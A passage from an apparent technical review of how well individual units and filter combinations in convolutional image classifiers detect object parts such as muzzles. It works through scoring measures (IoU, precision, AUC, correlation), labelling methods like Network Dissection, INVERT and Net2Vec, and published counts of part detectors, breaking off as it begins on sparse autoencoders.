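They report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank. The cut-off is therefore adequate for comparing networks, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular unit detects muzzles.

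The activation threshold affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues varied it from the top 0.25 per cent of responses to the top 4 per cent. At looser thresholds, more units matched general labels such as colours. One unit matched horses and another matched paintings at the standard threshold, but both matched "brown" at a looser one. A tighter threshold missed some objects.

### A worked case

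Suppose a unit's detections cover 900 pixels of a photograph of a dog, and the mask for the dog's muzzle covers 400. The two regions share 300 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 300 / (900 + 400 − 300) = 0.30.

Precision is the proportion of the unit's pixels that lie inside the mask, and recall is the proportion of the mask that the unit covers.

| Label | Mask | Shared pixels | IoU | Precision | Recall |
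|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 400 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Head | 1,200 | 800 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 3,000 | 850 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

All three labels easily pass the cut-off of 0.04, but "head" is by far the best match. The unit covers three quarters of the muzzle, but it also covers 500 of the 800 pixels in the rest of the head, or 62.5 per cent, so it hardly distinguishes the muzzle from the forehead and ears. Someone who tested only "muzzle" might mistake it for a muzzle detector.

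A single photograph can also make a unit look more selective than it is. Suppose the unit marks another 3,100 pixels in photographs without muzzles. Its recall stays at 0.75, but its precision falls to 300/4,000, or 0.075, and its IoU to 300/4,100, or 0.073. It would still pass as a muzzle detector, even though more than nine tenths of the pixels it marks are outside muzzles.

### Which measure to use

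In the worked case, precision alone would favour "dog" and recall alone would favour "muzzle". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces two sanity tests for this kind of bias. It first shows that the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies all compare two lists of numbers. One list gives the unit's response to each input, and the other records whether the label applies to that input. An input can be a whole image, a pixel or a word.

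The missing labels test takes a correct label and deletes a random half of its positive cases. The extra labels test adds random positive cases until there are twice as many. Both changes make the label worse, so a good measure should give it a lower score. A measure passes if the score falls noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones that match their labels perfectly.

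The muzzle mask shows why recall or precision alone fails as a measure. If we delete a random half of the mask's pixels, 200 remain, and the unit covers about 150 of them. Recall is still 0.75, but IoU falls from 0.30 to 0.16. If we instead add 400 random pixels from elsewhere in a large dataset to the original mask, the unit covers hardly any of them. Precision stays at 0.33, but IoU falls to 0.21.

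Accuracy is the proportion of inputs on which the unit and the label agree. It fails as a test because most concepts are rare. Suppose a part appears in one image in 1,000 and a detector finds it perfectly, for an accuracy of 1. Removing the label from half of the images that contain the part lowers the accuracy only to 0.9995.

The table gives the percentage of real units for which each score fell, averaged over several vision and language settings. Precision and recall here describe the unit as a detector of parts. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's response.

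| Measure | Half the labels missing, % | Twice as many labels, % | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fails |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Passes |
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 93.7 | 99.8 | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | Passes |
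| Average precision, unit predicts label | 99.2 | 95.6 | Borderline |
| Average precision, label predicts unit | 95.6 | 99.5 | Passes |

A unit's AUC is the probability that it responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. Average precision in its usual form, in which the unit predicts the label, fell half a point short of the 90 per cent mark on the simulated units. It failed only for concepts present in half of the inputs. Most parts are far rarer than that, so this is a weak reason to avoid average precision.

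Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose correct labels they knew, mostly output units that stand for a class. They used each measure to score every pairing of a unit with a label, then checked how well it ranked the correct pairings above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and IoU 0.81. Average precision scored 0.84 when the label predicted the unit, but only 0.69 when the unit predicted the label.

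The comparison pools all the units, so a measure does badly if its scores aren't comparable between units, even if it usually picks the right label for each unit. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that output units may differ from the hidden units that people want to explain. The result is a good reason to prefer correlation for ranking labels, but it is weak evidence about any particular hidden unit.

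IoU is suitable when there are masks and the researcher wants to know whether the unit covers the same area as the part. However, it gives a low score to a unit that reliably marks only the tip of the muzzle. Average precision is better if finding the part matters more than covering it, or if there is no obvious threshold. It also works with boxes and points, once the researcher has decided how close a detection must be to count.

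Correlation uses how strongly the unit responds at each pixel, while IoU uses only whether the response is above the threshold. Adding the same constant to every response doesn't change the correlation, but it can change cosine similarity a lot. F1 ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Retrieval means ranking the photographs by the unit's strongest response in each and counting how many of the top ones contain the part. Only those few images need labels, so it is a quick first check. But it measures only precision at a high threshold, so it can't distinguish "muzzle" from a broader label such as "animal".

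### How a good score can mislead

Even a measure that passes both tests can only match units to the labels it is given. Unit 372 in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b matched "cat" best in Network Dissection, but it appears to detect whiskers that point to the left. Several other units in that layer look like curve or boundary detectors but got weak matches to objects that such an early layer seems unlikely to detect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection will miss concepts that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room. It can also miss narrow concepts, such as the leg of a wooden stool, which has a low IoU with "chair".

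Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, tested a unit whose best label was "African chameleon". They suspected that it responded to Chinese watermarks, which are common in some ImageNet classes. They added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, and the best label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The same check would work for the whisker unit. One could outline the whiskers in some photographs, label them as pointing left or right, and see whether either label fits the unit better than "cat". The images where a unit responds but its current label doesn't apply are often the best guide to the missing label.

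Parts that usually occur together are also hard to test separately. Nearly every photograph of a dog's muzzle also contains a nose, and most contain eyes. If the labels apply to whole images, a muzzle detector and an eye detector can get almost the same scores. Pixel masks help, but a unit may still respond over the muzzle only when there are eyes above it. Separating the two requires some photographs with a muzzle but no visible eyes, and others with eyes but a hidden muzzle.

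The rest of the object can also reveal where a part should be. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used this to improve a part detector that scored each candidate region by its own appearance. They added the class and appearance of the whole object and the expected position of the part, which raised mean average precision on PASCAL-Part by five points. The model predicts each part's position from the whole object. For a car seen from the side, it predicts that wheels are likely to be in square windows near the lower corners. It then scores each candidate's position by its overlap with these windows, regardless of the candidate's own appearance.

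A unit in an ordinary classifier could also use context, as DeepVoting did with the hidden licence plate, and get a high IoU without detecting the part's own appearance. To check, researchers can cover the muzzle with several kinds of mask and see whether the unit still responds, or move the muzzle to an unrelated photograph and see whether the unit responds to it there.

You can easily overestimate a unit if you look only at its strongest responses. Zhou and colleagues found a mixture of channels whose top images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single channel. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) describes the same problem in a scene classifier, whose units responded to most images that fitted their labels but could also respond to many that didn't.

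Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured hits and false alarms for units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors. The units missed many instances of their objects and often responded when the object was absent. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their standard is demanding because it requires a single hidden unit to classify objects reliably. They also studied objects, not parts. But their results show that a unit can pass Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 without being a reliable detector.

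Coarse activation maps can instead make a good detector look poor. Each position in ResNet-50's last map represents a square of 1,024 pixels, but the muzzle in the worked case covers only 400. If a unit marked only one square and the whole muzzle lay inside it, the IoU would be 0.39. Enlarging the map smooths its edges but cannot restore the missing detail, and Zhou and colleagues add that the enlarged map may be a few pixels out of place. To estimate the highest realistic score, one can shrink the muzzle mask to the size of the activation map, enlarge it again and calculate its IoU with the original mask.

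Some matches are luck. To see how many, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, and after the researchers retrained the later layers, the network classified scenes about as well as before (51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9). But Network Dissection found 80 per cent fewer different concepts. Most of the matches therefore depend on the particular channels that training produced. Since even a random mixture can match something, a researcher should choose the label on one set of photographs and score it on another.

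### Labels without masks

Drawing part masks is slow, so several methods use labels for whole images instead. INVERT, a method by Bykov and colleagues, averages each activation map into one number per image. It then looks for the label with the highest AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the label produces a stronger response than a random image without it. INVERT can also join labels with "and", "or" and "not", which helps with units that respond to several things.

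Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on the output units of three ImageNet classifiers, where each unit's correct label is its class. INVERT labelled 73 to 87 per cent of the units correctly, and Network Dissection only 19 to 20 per cent. The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because these units produce one number per image, not a map that can be compared with a mask. The masks were also just rough boxes around the objects. On two networks that outline objects pixel by pixel, INVERT scored 98.8 and 95.2 per cent, and Network Dissection 95.1 and 95.2 per cent.

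AUC fails the missing labels test, so we would expect INVERT to choose labels that are too narrow, and Bykov and colleagues observed this. The label with the highest AUC was usually a single ImageNet class, which covers one image in 1,000. They therefore let the user set a minimum label size, and the broader labels had lower scores.

INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability of an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one if the unit's responses were unrelated to the label. This is hard to interpret because the search covers so many labels. Bykov and colleagues used 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, so a unit with random responses would pass at the usual 5 per cent level for about 74 of them. A stricter level or new photographs would solve this. But even a real association doesn't show that the label is right, as with the chameleon unit.

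CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, doesn't need people to label the images. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to estimate how well each word on a list fits each image. It then looks for a word that fits the images the unit responds to most strongly. One version of its scoring rule penalizes words that fit most images, to avoid giving every unit a generic label such as "photograph". The list can be very long, but errors in CLIP can make the unit's label wrong.

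INVERT and CLIP-Dissect have the same weakness when testing for parts, because neither uses the position of the unit's response. A photograph of a dog usually counts as an example of "dog", "head" and "muzzle". These methods are useful for suggesting labels, including labels for things nobody thought to outline, but distinguishing a part from the whole object requires masks, crops or photographs in which the part is hidden.

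### How certain is the label?

A score from a limited set of photographs is only an estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on its error. Suppose there are C labels and we want all of their estimated scores to be within a margin r of the true values, with probability 1 − δ. For common measures, including accuracy and IoU, the margin is

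r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

For accuracy, n is the number of images. For IoU, it is the number of images in which the unit is active, the label applies, or both, because the other images don't affect the score. The label with the highest estimated score has a true score within 2r of the highest true score.

With Broden's 1,197 labels and a probability of 95 per cent, a margin of 0.04 requires about 3,400 relevant images for each label. The average part in Broden has 854. If those were the only relevant images, the margin would be 0.08, twice Network Dissection's cut-off. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller. It is also based on images rather than pixels, so it is only a rough guide for Network Dissection. Still, it suggests that a part with ten example images is not worth ranking by small differences in IoU.

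AUC needs more data when the concept is rare, since it compares images that have the concept with images that don't. In simulations where one image in 1,000 had the concept, estimates of AUC and recall had much larger errors than those of precision and IoU. Accuracy had the smallest errors, but it failed both sanity tests, so a precise estimate of it wouldn't help.

Yan and colleagues also tested how much the best label depends on the choice of photographs. They drew 100 new sets from the original photographs, allowing repeats, and ran the labelling method on each. For each unit, they listed the labels it received, starting with the most frequent, until the list covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a unit gets "muzzle" 97 times, its list has only that label. If it gets "muzzle" 50 times, "head" 46 times and "nose" four times, its list has both "muzzle" and "head", and the evidence isn't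 enough to choose between them.

On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because it uses where in the image a unit responds. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and sometimes puzzlingly abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". But CLIP-Dissect also found some plausible labels that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for one unit.

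Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that such a set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other label's by some fixed amount. The right label for the whisker unit is not on the list, so all 100 runs could still give "cat". The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all use the same photographs, so the guaranteed probability may be too high.

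### Can people predict the response?

People can also judge a label directly. Zhou and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the regions where a unit responded most strongly, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The raters didn't know whether the phrase came from Network Dissection or a person. For units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that Network Dissection had matched with parts, raters accepted its labels in 75 per cent of votes and the human ones in 88 per cent. Some of the disagreements were about how to describe the same pattern, as when Network Dissection labelled a unit "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines".

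This procedure has the same weakness as retrieval, because raters never see the images that produce weak responses. If a unit responds only to dogs' muzzles, raters will accept "animal" as readily as "muzzle". A better test is whether someone can use the label to predict the unit's response to any image, including a cow, an empty lawn or a dog seen from behind.

One way to run this test is to choose images at random, ask people whether the label applies to each, and correlate their answers with the unit's responses. Most random images contain no muzzle, so people spend nearly all of their effort confirming its absence. A common shortcut is to choose half of the images from those that produce the strongest responses and the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation fails the extra labels test when this shortcut is used. The score fell for only 60 per cent of real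 units, compared with nearly 100 per cent without the shortcut, because the strongest responses dominate the sample.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a cheaper method that still estimates the match over all images. It uses importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative images more often and weights their answers to correct for this. This reduces the cost by a factor of about 30. Because raters make mistakes, the method also combines their answers statistically, which reduces the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

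Another version of the test uses no label. As Oikarinen and colleagues describe it, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a new image was similar to them. Someone could answer correctly for the whisker unit without having a word for what it detects. Correct answers would show that people can recognise what the unit responds to, but not that it is a part with a name.

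## How many human parts do single filters and groups of filters capture?

In the most detailed count, about a third of the parts tested had a group of filters that detected them at least moderately well. None of the muzzles, ears and eyes with published scores reached that level. This count and most others in this section come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet, so they are weak evidence about newer classifiers. This section counts a filter and the channel it produces as one unit.

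### A test of 105 parts

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested AlexNet on 105 parts of 16 kinds of object from PASCAL-Part. Their main network was trained on ImageNet labels and then on boxes around whole objects, but never on part labels.

They treated every peak in a filter's activation map as a detection, with the peak's height as its confidence. To score a detection they also needed a box. The receptive field makes a poor box because in AlexNet's last convolutional layer it is 163 pixels wide, which covers most of the object, and much of it has little influence on the response. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) moved a small patch of random pixels across the images that most activated each unit and recorded where it changed the response. After the pooling step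 that follows this layer, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected the response was only about 70 pixels wide on average.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore fitted a correction for each pair of filter and part. It predicts the centre, width and height of a better box from weighted sums of the peak's position and the nine activations in the 3 × 3 square around it. A detection counted as correct if its box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.4 with a true box. With the best filter in the last layer for each part, the correction raised the mean average precision (AP) from 6.1 to 19.0 out of 100.

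They also looked for groups of filters, pooling the detections of all the members. With 256 filters there are far too many possible groups to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It started from 200 random groups of about five filters each, then for 100 generations recombined and altered the groups with the highest AP. The best groups had 19 filters on average and a mean AP of 24.2.

Pooling the same number of individually best filters gave 18.8, slightly worse than one filter alone, because these filters often found the same examples and added false alarms. Pooling all 256 filters gave 9.2. The successful groups seem to work because their members respond to different appearances of a part, such as large and small wheels.

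Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' main criterion for detecting a part was an AP above 30 for the best group of filters in the last layer. The network met it for 34 of the 105 parts. For 71 parts, the best group found more than half of the true examples. This count is higher because it ignores false alarms. For many parts, the network therefore has filters that respond to most examples but also to many other things.

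Even 34 is probably an overestimate. The test used only crops of the kind of object that has the part, so a muzzle detector that also responded to sofas would not have scored lower for it. The same photographs were also used to fit the boxes, choose the filters and calculate the scores.

### Muzzles, ears and eyes

The table gives the AP of the best single filter in each layer and of the best group in layer 5. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues list scores for parts of seven kinds of object, but dogs are not included, so the cow's muzzle is the closest match to the example used so far.

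| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Best group, layer 5 | Filters in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's muzzle | 3.4 | 4.9 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 22 |
| Cat's ear | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 17.5 | 20.3 | 10 |
| Horse's ear | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
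| Person's head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Horse's torso | 48.7 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Mean of 105 parts | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

The muzzle comes closest to the mark of 30, but only with 22 filters. The score for the eye peaks in layers 2 and 3 and then drops. Coarser maps can't explain the drop, since AlexNet's maps have 13 × 13 positions in layers 3, 4 and 5. The later layers may merge the eye into larger patterns, as the score for the whole head keeps rising, but nobody has tested this explanation here.

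The torso scores show a weakness in the method. Filters in layer 1 are 11 pixels wide and respond to edges and colours, yet one of them scores 48.7 for a horse's torso. This is possible because each crop shows one horse stretched to a standard size, with the torso near the middle, so the box correction can estimate where the torso is from the position of almost any peak. Without the correction, layer 1 filters score zero on these parts. A cow's torso (43.1) and the body of a bottle (73.0) also pass 30 with a single layer 1 filter, so at least three of the 34 successes are poor evidence of a part detector. The muzzle scores used the same correction in every layer, so their rise from 3.4 to 16.7 must come mostly from the filters.

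Larger parts generally had higher AP, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's AP and its size relative to the object. Exceptions included bicycle wheels and people's heads, which cover about a fifth of the object but have an AP of around 60. For people's heads, the search couldn't improve on a single filter.

### What people saw in the same filters

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as door handles, so a comparison with its labels can miss filters that detect those parts. In a second experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had two annotators judge what the filters responded to. For each of the 256 filters in the last layer and each of the 16 object classes, an annotator looked at the ten crops with the strongest responses and decided whether at least seven showed the same thing. The annotators divided the work, but both judged one of the classes, and there they chose the same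 type of answer 79 per cent of the time.

For each kind of object, an average of 7 per cent of the filters (18 of 256) matched one of its parts. Another 3 per cent matched background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent matched something else, often a colour, a texture, a piece of a part or several parts together. Most of the rest showed no consistent pattern. The share of filters that match a part of at least one kind of object may be higher than 7 per cent.

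Some filters matched the same part on different objects, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. One filter matched car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. It may be polysemantic, or all three parts may share a visual cue that people overlook.

The annotators recognised 59 of the 105 PASCAL-Part parts in at least one filter, compared with 34 by AP. They also recognised 29 parts that the dataset doesn't include, such as a dog's forehead. The annotators matched more of the dataset's parts than AP did largely because they saw only the ten strongest responses, whereas AP counts every missed part and false alarm and also requires an accurate box.

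This is one reason casual inspection had suggested that part detectors were common. Earlier studies, such as Zeiler and Fergus's from 2014, showed a few images with strong responses. Another reason, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest, is that the filters that matter most for classification are unusually likely to match parts.

To find those filters, they set one filter's map to zero at a time and measured the average drop in the score for the correct class. They counted a filter as important if its drop exceeded two standard deviations, calculated over all 256 filters. About nine filters per class passed. That count alone is not very informative, because about six would pass if the drops followed a bell curve around zero. Removing whole sets of filters is more informative. The average score was 69.2 with all filters. Removing the nine or so important filters lowered it by 48.6, and removing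 the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8.

Of the important filters, 40 per cent, or about four per class, matched a part. Another 30 per cent matched other patterns, mostly pieces or combinations of parts, and 18 per cent matched nothing the annotators could identify.

They also blacked out each part in the photographs and measured the drop in the class score. Wheels and doors mattered most for cars, windows for buses and heads for cats. Parts that caused larger drops also tended to have better detectors (a correlation of 0.65), and the study concludes that networks learn the parts that help them to recognise objects. But size could explain this. Larger parts caused much larger drops (0.87) and had better detectors (0.7). The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

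(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12

The published correlations are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2. The black shape itself may also cause some of the drop, as in other masking tests.

### Objects in place of parts

The training task affects which detectors appear. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the group search on an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet labels, the mean AP in the last layer was 23.2, close to the 24.2 of the network also trained on object boxes. An AlexNet trained to classify scenes reached only 18.1. The deeper VGG-16 reached 26.1 with box training and 22.1 without, so greater depth alone didn't produce better part detectors.

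Zhou, Khosla and colleagues compared two networks with the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Paid workers looked at the 60 image regions that most activated each unit, named the common theme and marked any regions that didn't fit. The comparison used only units for which more than 75 per cent of the regions fitted the theme, which were about 60 per cent of the units in each layer.

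The ImageNet network had more part units than the scene network, and they were most common around the fourth of its five convolutional layers. In its last convolutional layer, 15 of the 256 units responded to dogs, and several more responded to parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. A dog classifier built on this layer could therefore rely heavily on units for whole dogs. The scene network had more units for whole objects, although none of its labels were for objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine responded to people, and six each responded to a particular kind of lamp. Another 115 units did not detect objects.

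A bedroom is made up of objects roughly as a dog is made up of parts. When Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed as much as possible from photographs of bedrooms without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87 per cent of cases. They also found that the number of units for each object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scenes and 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene. These correlations support the idea that training produces detectors for whatever helps to separate the classes, and they don't depend on blacking anything out.

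### Counts from Network Dissection

Network Dissection matches each unit with the label whose mask it fits best. Zhou and colleagues checked these labels against short descriptions written by people, which also give a count of units by type. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the first account of the method, specifies that the units belong to an AlexNet trained on scenes.

| Type of unit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
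|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| All units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

Part detectors make up 16 of the 256 units in the last layer, or 6 per cent. This is close to the 7 per cent that matched parts in the other AlexNet, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the 7 per cent was averaged over kinds of object and came from a network trained on objects.

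The newest of these counts is from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). They examined a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene, using masks from another network instead of human outlines, so any errors in those masks carry over into the results. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 different objects and 22 different parts. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 objects and 25 parts. Parts therefore peak slightly before whole objects, as expected if later layers combine parts into objects. They also found more part units than object units (41 versus 19) in one middle layer of a network that generates pictures of kitchens.

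Zhou and colleagues also compared many networks by how many different labels of any type matched a unit in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The measure may favour large networks, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a label. Networks trained on scenes matched more labels than those trained on ImageNet. Most of the matches are with objects, so this is consistent with the finding that scene training produces weaker part detectors.

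Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture units and few object units. Some part units still appeared, including units for people's heads in the puzzle network and in a network that learned to colour grey photographs.

Three AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations to speed up training, reduced the number considerably while accuracy rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this step lets the network mix its channels more freely. A classifier can therefore be just as accurate with fewer units that people can name.

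Part and object units began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the scene photographs. Further training can also change what a unit detects. After an ImageNet network was trained on scenes, one dog unit became a horse unit, another became a cow unit, and only 54 per cent of the last layer's units kept their label.

### Parts as clusters of activations

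Counting single filters misses any part that a network represents with many channels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for such parts by treating all the activations at one position as a single vector. They collected these vectors from VGG-16 for photographs of one kind of vehicle, scaled them to the same length and grouped similar ones with a standard clustering method. The centre of each cluster is a visual concept, the kind of unit that later supplied the votes in compositional voting.

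The clustering needs no part labels, which are used only for evaluation. A visual concept produces a detection wherever the network's vector is close enough to the cluster's centre. Wang and colleagues compared these detections with marked points on the vehicles, such as headlights, and for each point chose the visual concept with the highest AP. They did the same for single filters. They also trained a classifier on the vectors with labelled examples to estimate how well a supervised method could do.

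For cars, the mean AP was 0.38 for the best single filters, 0.45 for the best visual concepts and 0.58 for the trained classifier. For motorbikes, the figures were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers roughly estimated that 70 per cent of the visual concepts collected image patches that looked alike, compared with 30 per cent of the filters.

The scores depend on a generous rule that counted a detection as correct if it was within 56 pixels of the marked point, in crops whose shorter side was 224 pixels. Single visual concepts scored far lower in the later voting study, which used a stricter rule but also different labelled parts.

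Visual concepts and parts also don't correspond one to one. Some visual concepts responded to two, three or four parts that look alike, such as the centre of a bicycle wheel and the chain ring. Others responded to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes. Several could also each cover a different piece of the same part.

### Weighted combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used labels to find the combination directly. They started from Network Dissection's thresholds, so that each filter k is simply on or off at each position p. They then fitted a weight w_k to every filter and computed

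M(p) = σ( Σ_k w_k · [a_k(p) > T_k] )

The bracket is 1 if the filter's activation is above its threshold T_k and 0 otherwise. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the position counts as part of a muzzle if M(p) is above one half. A single filter is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

They fitted AlexNet's filters to 682 labels with masks from Broden, the image collection used in Network Dissection, and tested the results on new photographs. In the first layer, combining filters did at least as well as using the best single filter for 92 per cent of the labels. In the last layer, it did so for 76 per cent, which suggests that single filters become more useful with depth but seldom capture all the layer's information about a part or object. Outlining parts worked best with about eight filters from the last layer, and outlining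 whole objects needed about 16. Adding more filters worsened the results for parts because the fitting became unstable.

Both the fitting and the scoring used only photographs that contain the labelled thing. A muzzle combination was therefore never penalized for marking a rug in a photograph without a muzzle. That kind of error sharply lowered the IoU in the earlier worked case. Fong and Vedaldi also ran a second test that included photographs without the labelled thing. They averaged each filter's map over the image and fitted weights to predict whether the label applied anywhere in it. Combinations did at least as well as the best single filter for 88 per cent of labels in the last layer, but most kinds of label needed up to 50 filters.

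The two tests produced different weights for the same word. With weights fitted to masks, the label most similar to "dog" was "cat", while with weights fitted to whole images, it was "muzzle", followed by "paw". If nearly every photograph of a muzzle also shows the rest of the animal, the "muzzle" weights fitted to whole images can score well by detecting the animal, which makes them weak evidence that the layer represents muzzles separately.

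Filters also belong to many combinations. One filter in AlexNet's last layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and helps identify all three.

### One part in several regions

A weighted sum represents a part as a single direction in the layer's activations. This fails if different views of the part lie in different regions. Suppose a muzzle seen from the front sets two channels to (1, 0), a muzzle in profile sets them to (0, 1), and the toe of a dark shoe sets them to (0.5, 0.5). Any weighted sum with a threshold that accepts both muzzles must also accept the shoe, because the shoe lies halfway between them. Two separate detectors, one for each view, can accept both muzzles and reject the shoe.

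Like the two detectors, the groups of filters in the AlexNet test pool separate detections. Their success with parts that vary in appearance and the six units for different lamps suggest that some parts and objects occupy several regions. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) is motivated by the same possibility. It classes Network Dissection and Net2Vec as global methods, which use one filter or one set of weights for each concept, and compares them with vectors that describe a concept locally.

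### Why a fitted combination is weaker evidence

Part of the rise from 16.7 to 26.2 may be luck, because the genetic algorithm was scored on the same photographs it used to search for groups of filters. The group for the cow's muzzle has 22 filters, and there are about 3 × 10³¹ ways to choose 22 filters out of 256. Picking the single best of 256 filters leaves only a little room for luck.

Fitted weights are even more flexible. With 256 weights and a bias, one can almost always divide 257 examples into any two groups, even random ones, so a perfect fit to 20 photographs of muzzles would be no evidence that the filters capture muzzles. Testing on new photographs reveals this overfitting. Net2Vec's combinations did worse than single filters mainly when examples were scarce. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 such cases involved labels with at most 20 positive examples.

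New photographs can't settle whether the network itself computes the combination. The pixels also contain all the information about where the muzzle is, and nobody would call them a muzzle detector. The earlier experiment that replaced AlexNet's channels with random mixtures makes the difference clear. Single units matched far fewer labels afterwards. But any weighted sum of the original channels is also a weighted sum of the mixtures, with other weights, so the best possible combination was exactly as good as before. A good combination therefore shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer, while a match with a single unit also reveals something about that particular channel. (Net2Vec applies a threshold to each filter first, so its own scores could change somewhat.)

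Visual concepts fall between single filters and groups of filters. The clustering never uses part labels, so researchers can use the labels only to choose a cluster, much as they would choose a single filter. But researchers add the clustering step themselves, and VGG-16 doesn't compute distances to the cluster centres.

A low score for single filters doesn't prove that a network lacks a muzzle feature. The next layer computes weighted sums, so it can use a muzzle signal spread over 22 channels as easily as one in a single channel. One can test a fitted combination of filters by fitting the same number of weights to an untrained network of the same design. If that combination outlines muzzles almost as well, most of the original's success comes from the fitting and the image rather than from what the classifier learned.

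## Do learned dictionaries and prototypes match parts better?

Net2Vec needed human-annotated masks to find its combinations of filters, so a good combination could come as much from the fitting as from the network. Sparse autoencoders and some prototype models learn combinations without part labels. People find dictionary entries easier to interpret than single channels, and the newest prototype method follows the outlines of parts more closely than sparse autoencoders trained on the same network. But the match is still loose, with an average intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.16 between each part and that method's best concept for it.

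### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

The TopK sparse autoencoder, a widely used type, works on one patch token at a time. If x is the token's vector, it computes

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) ), x̂ = W_dec z + b

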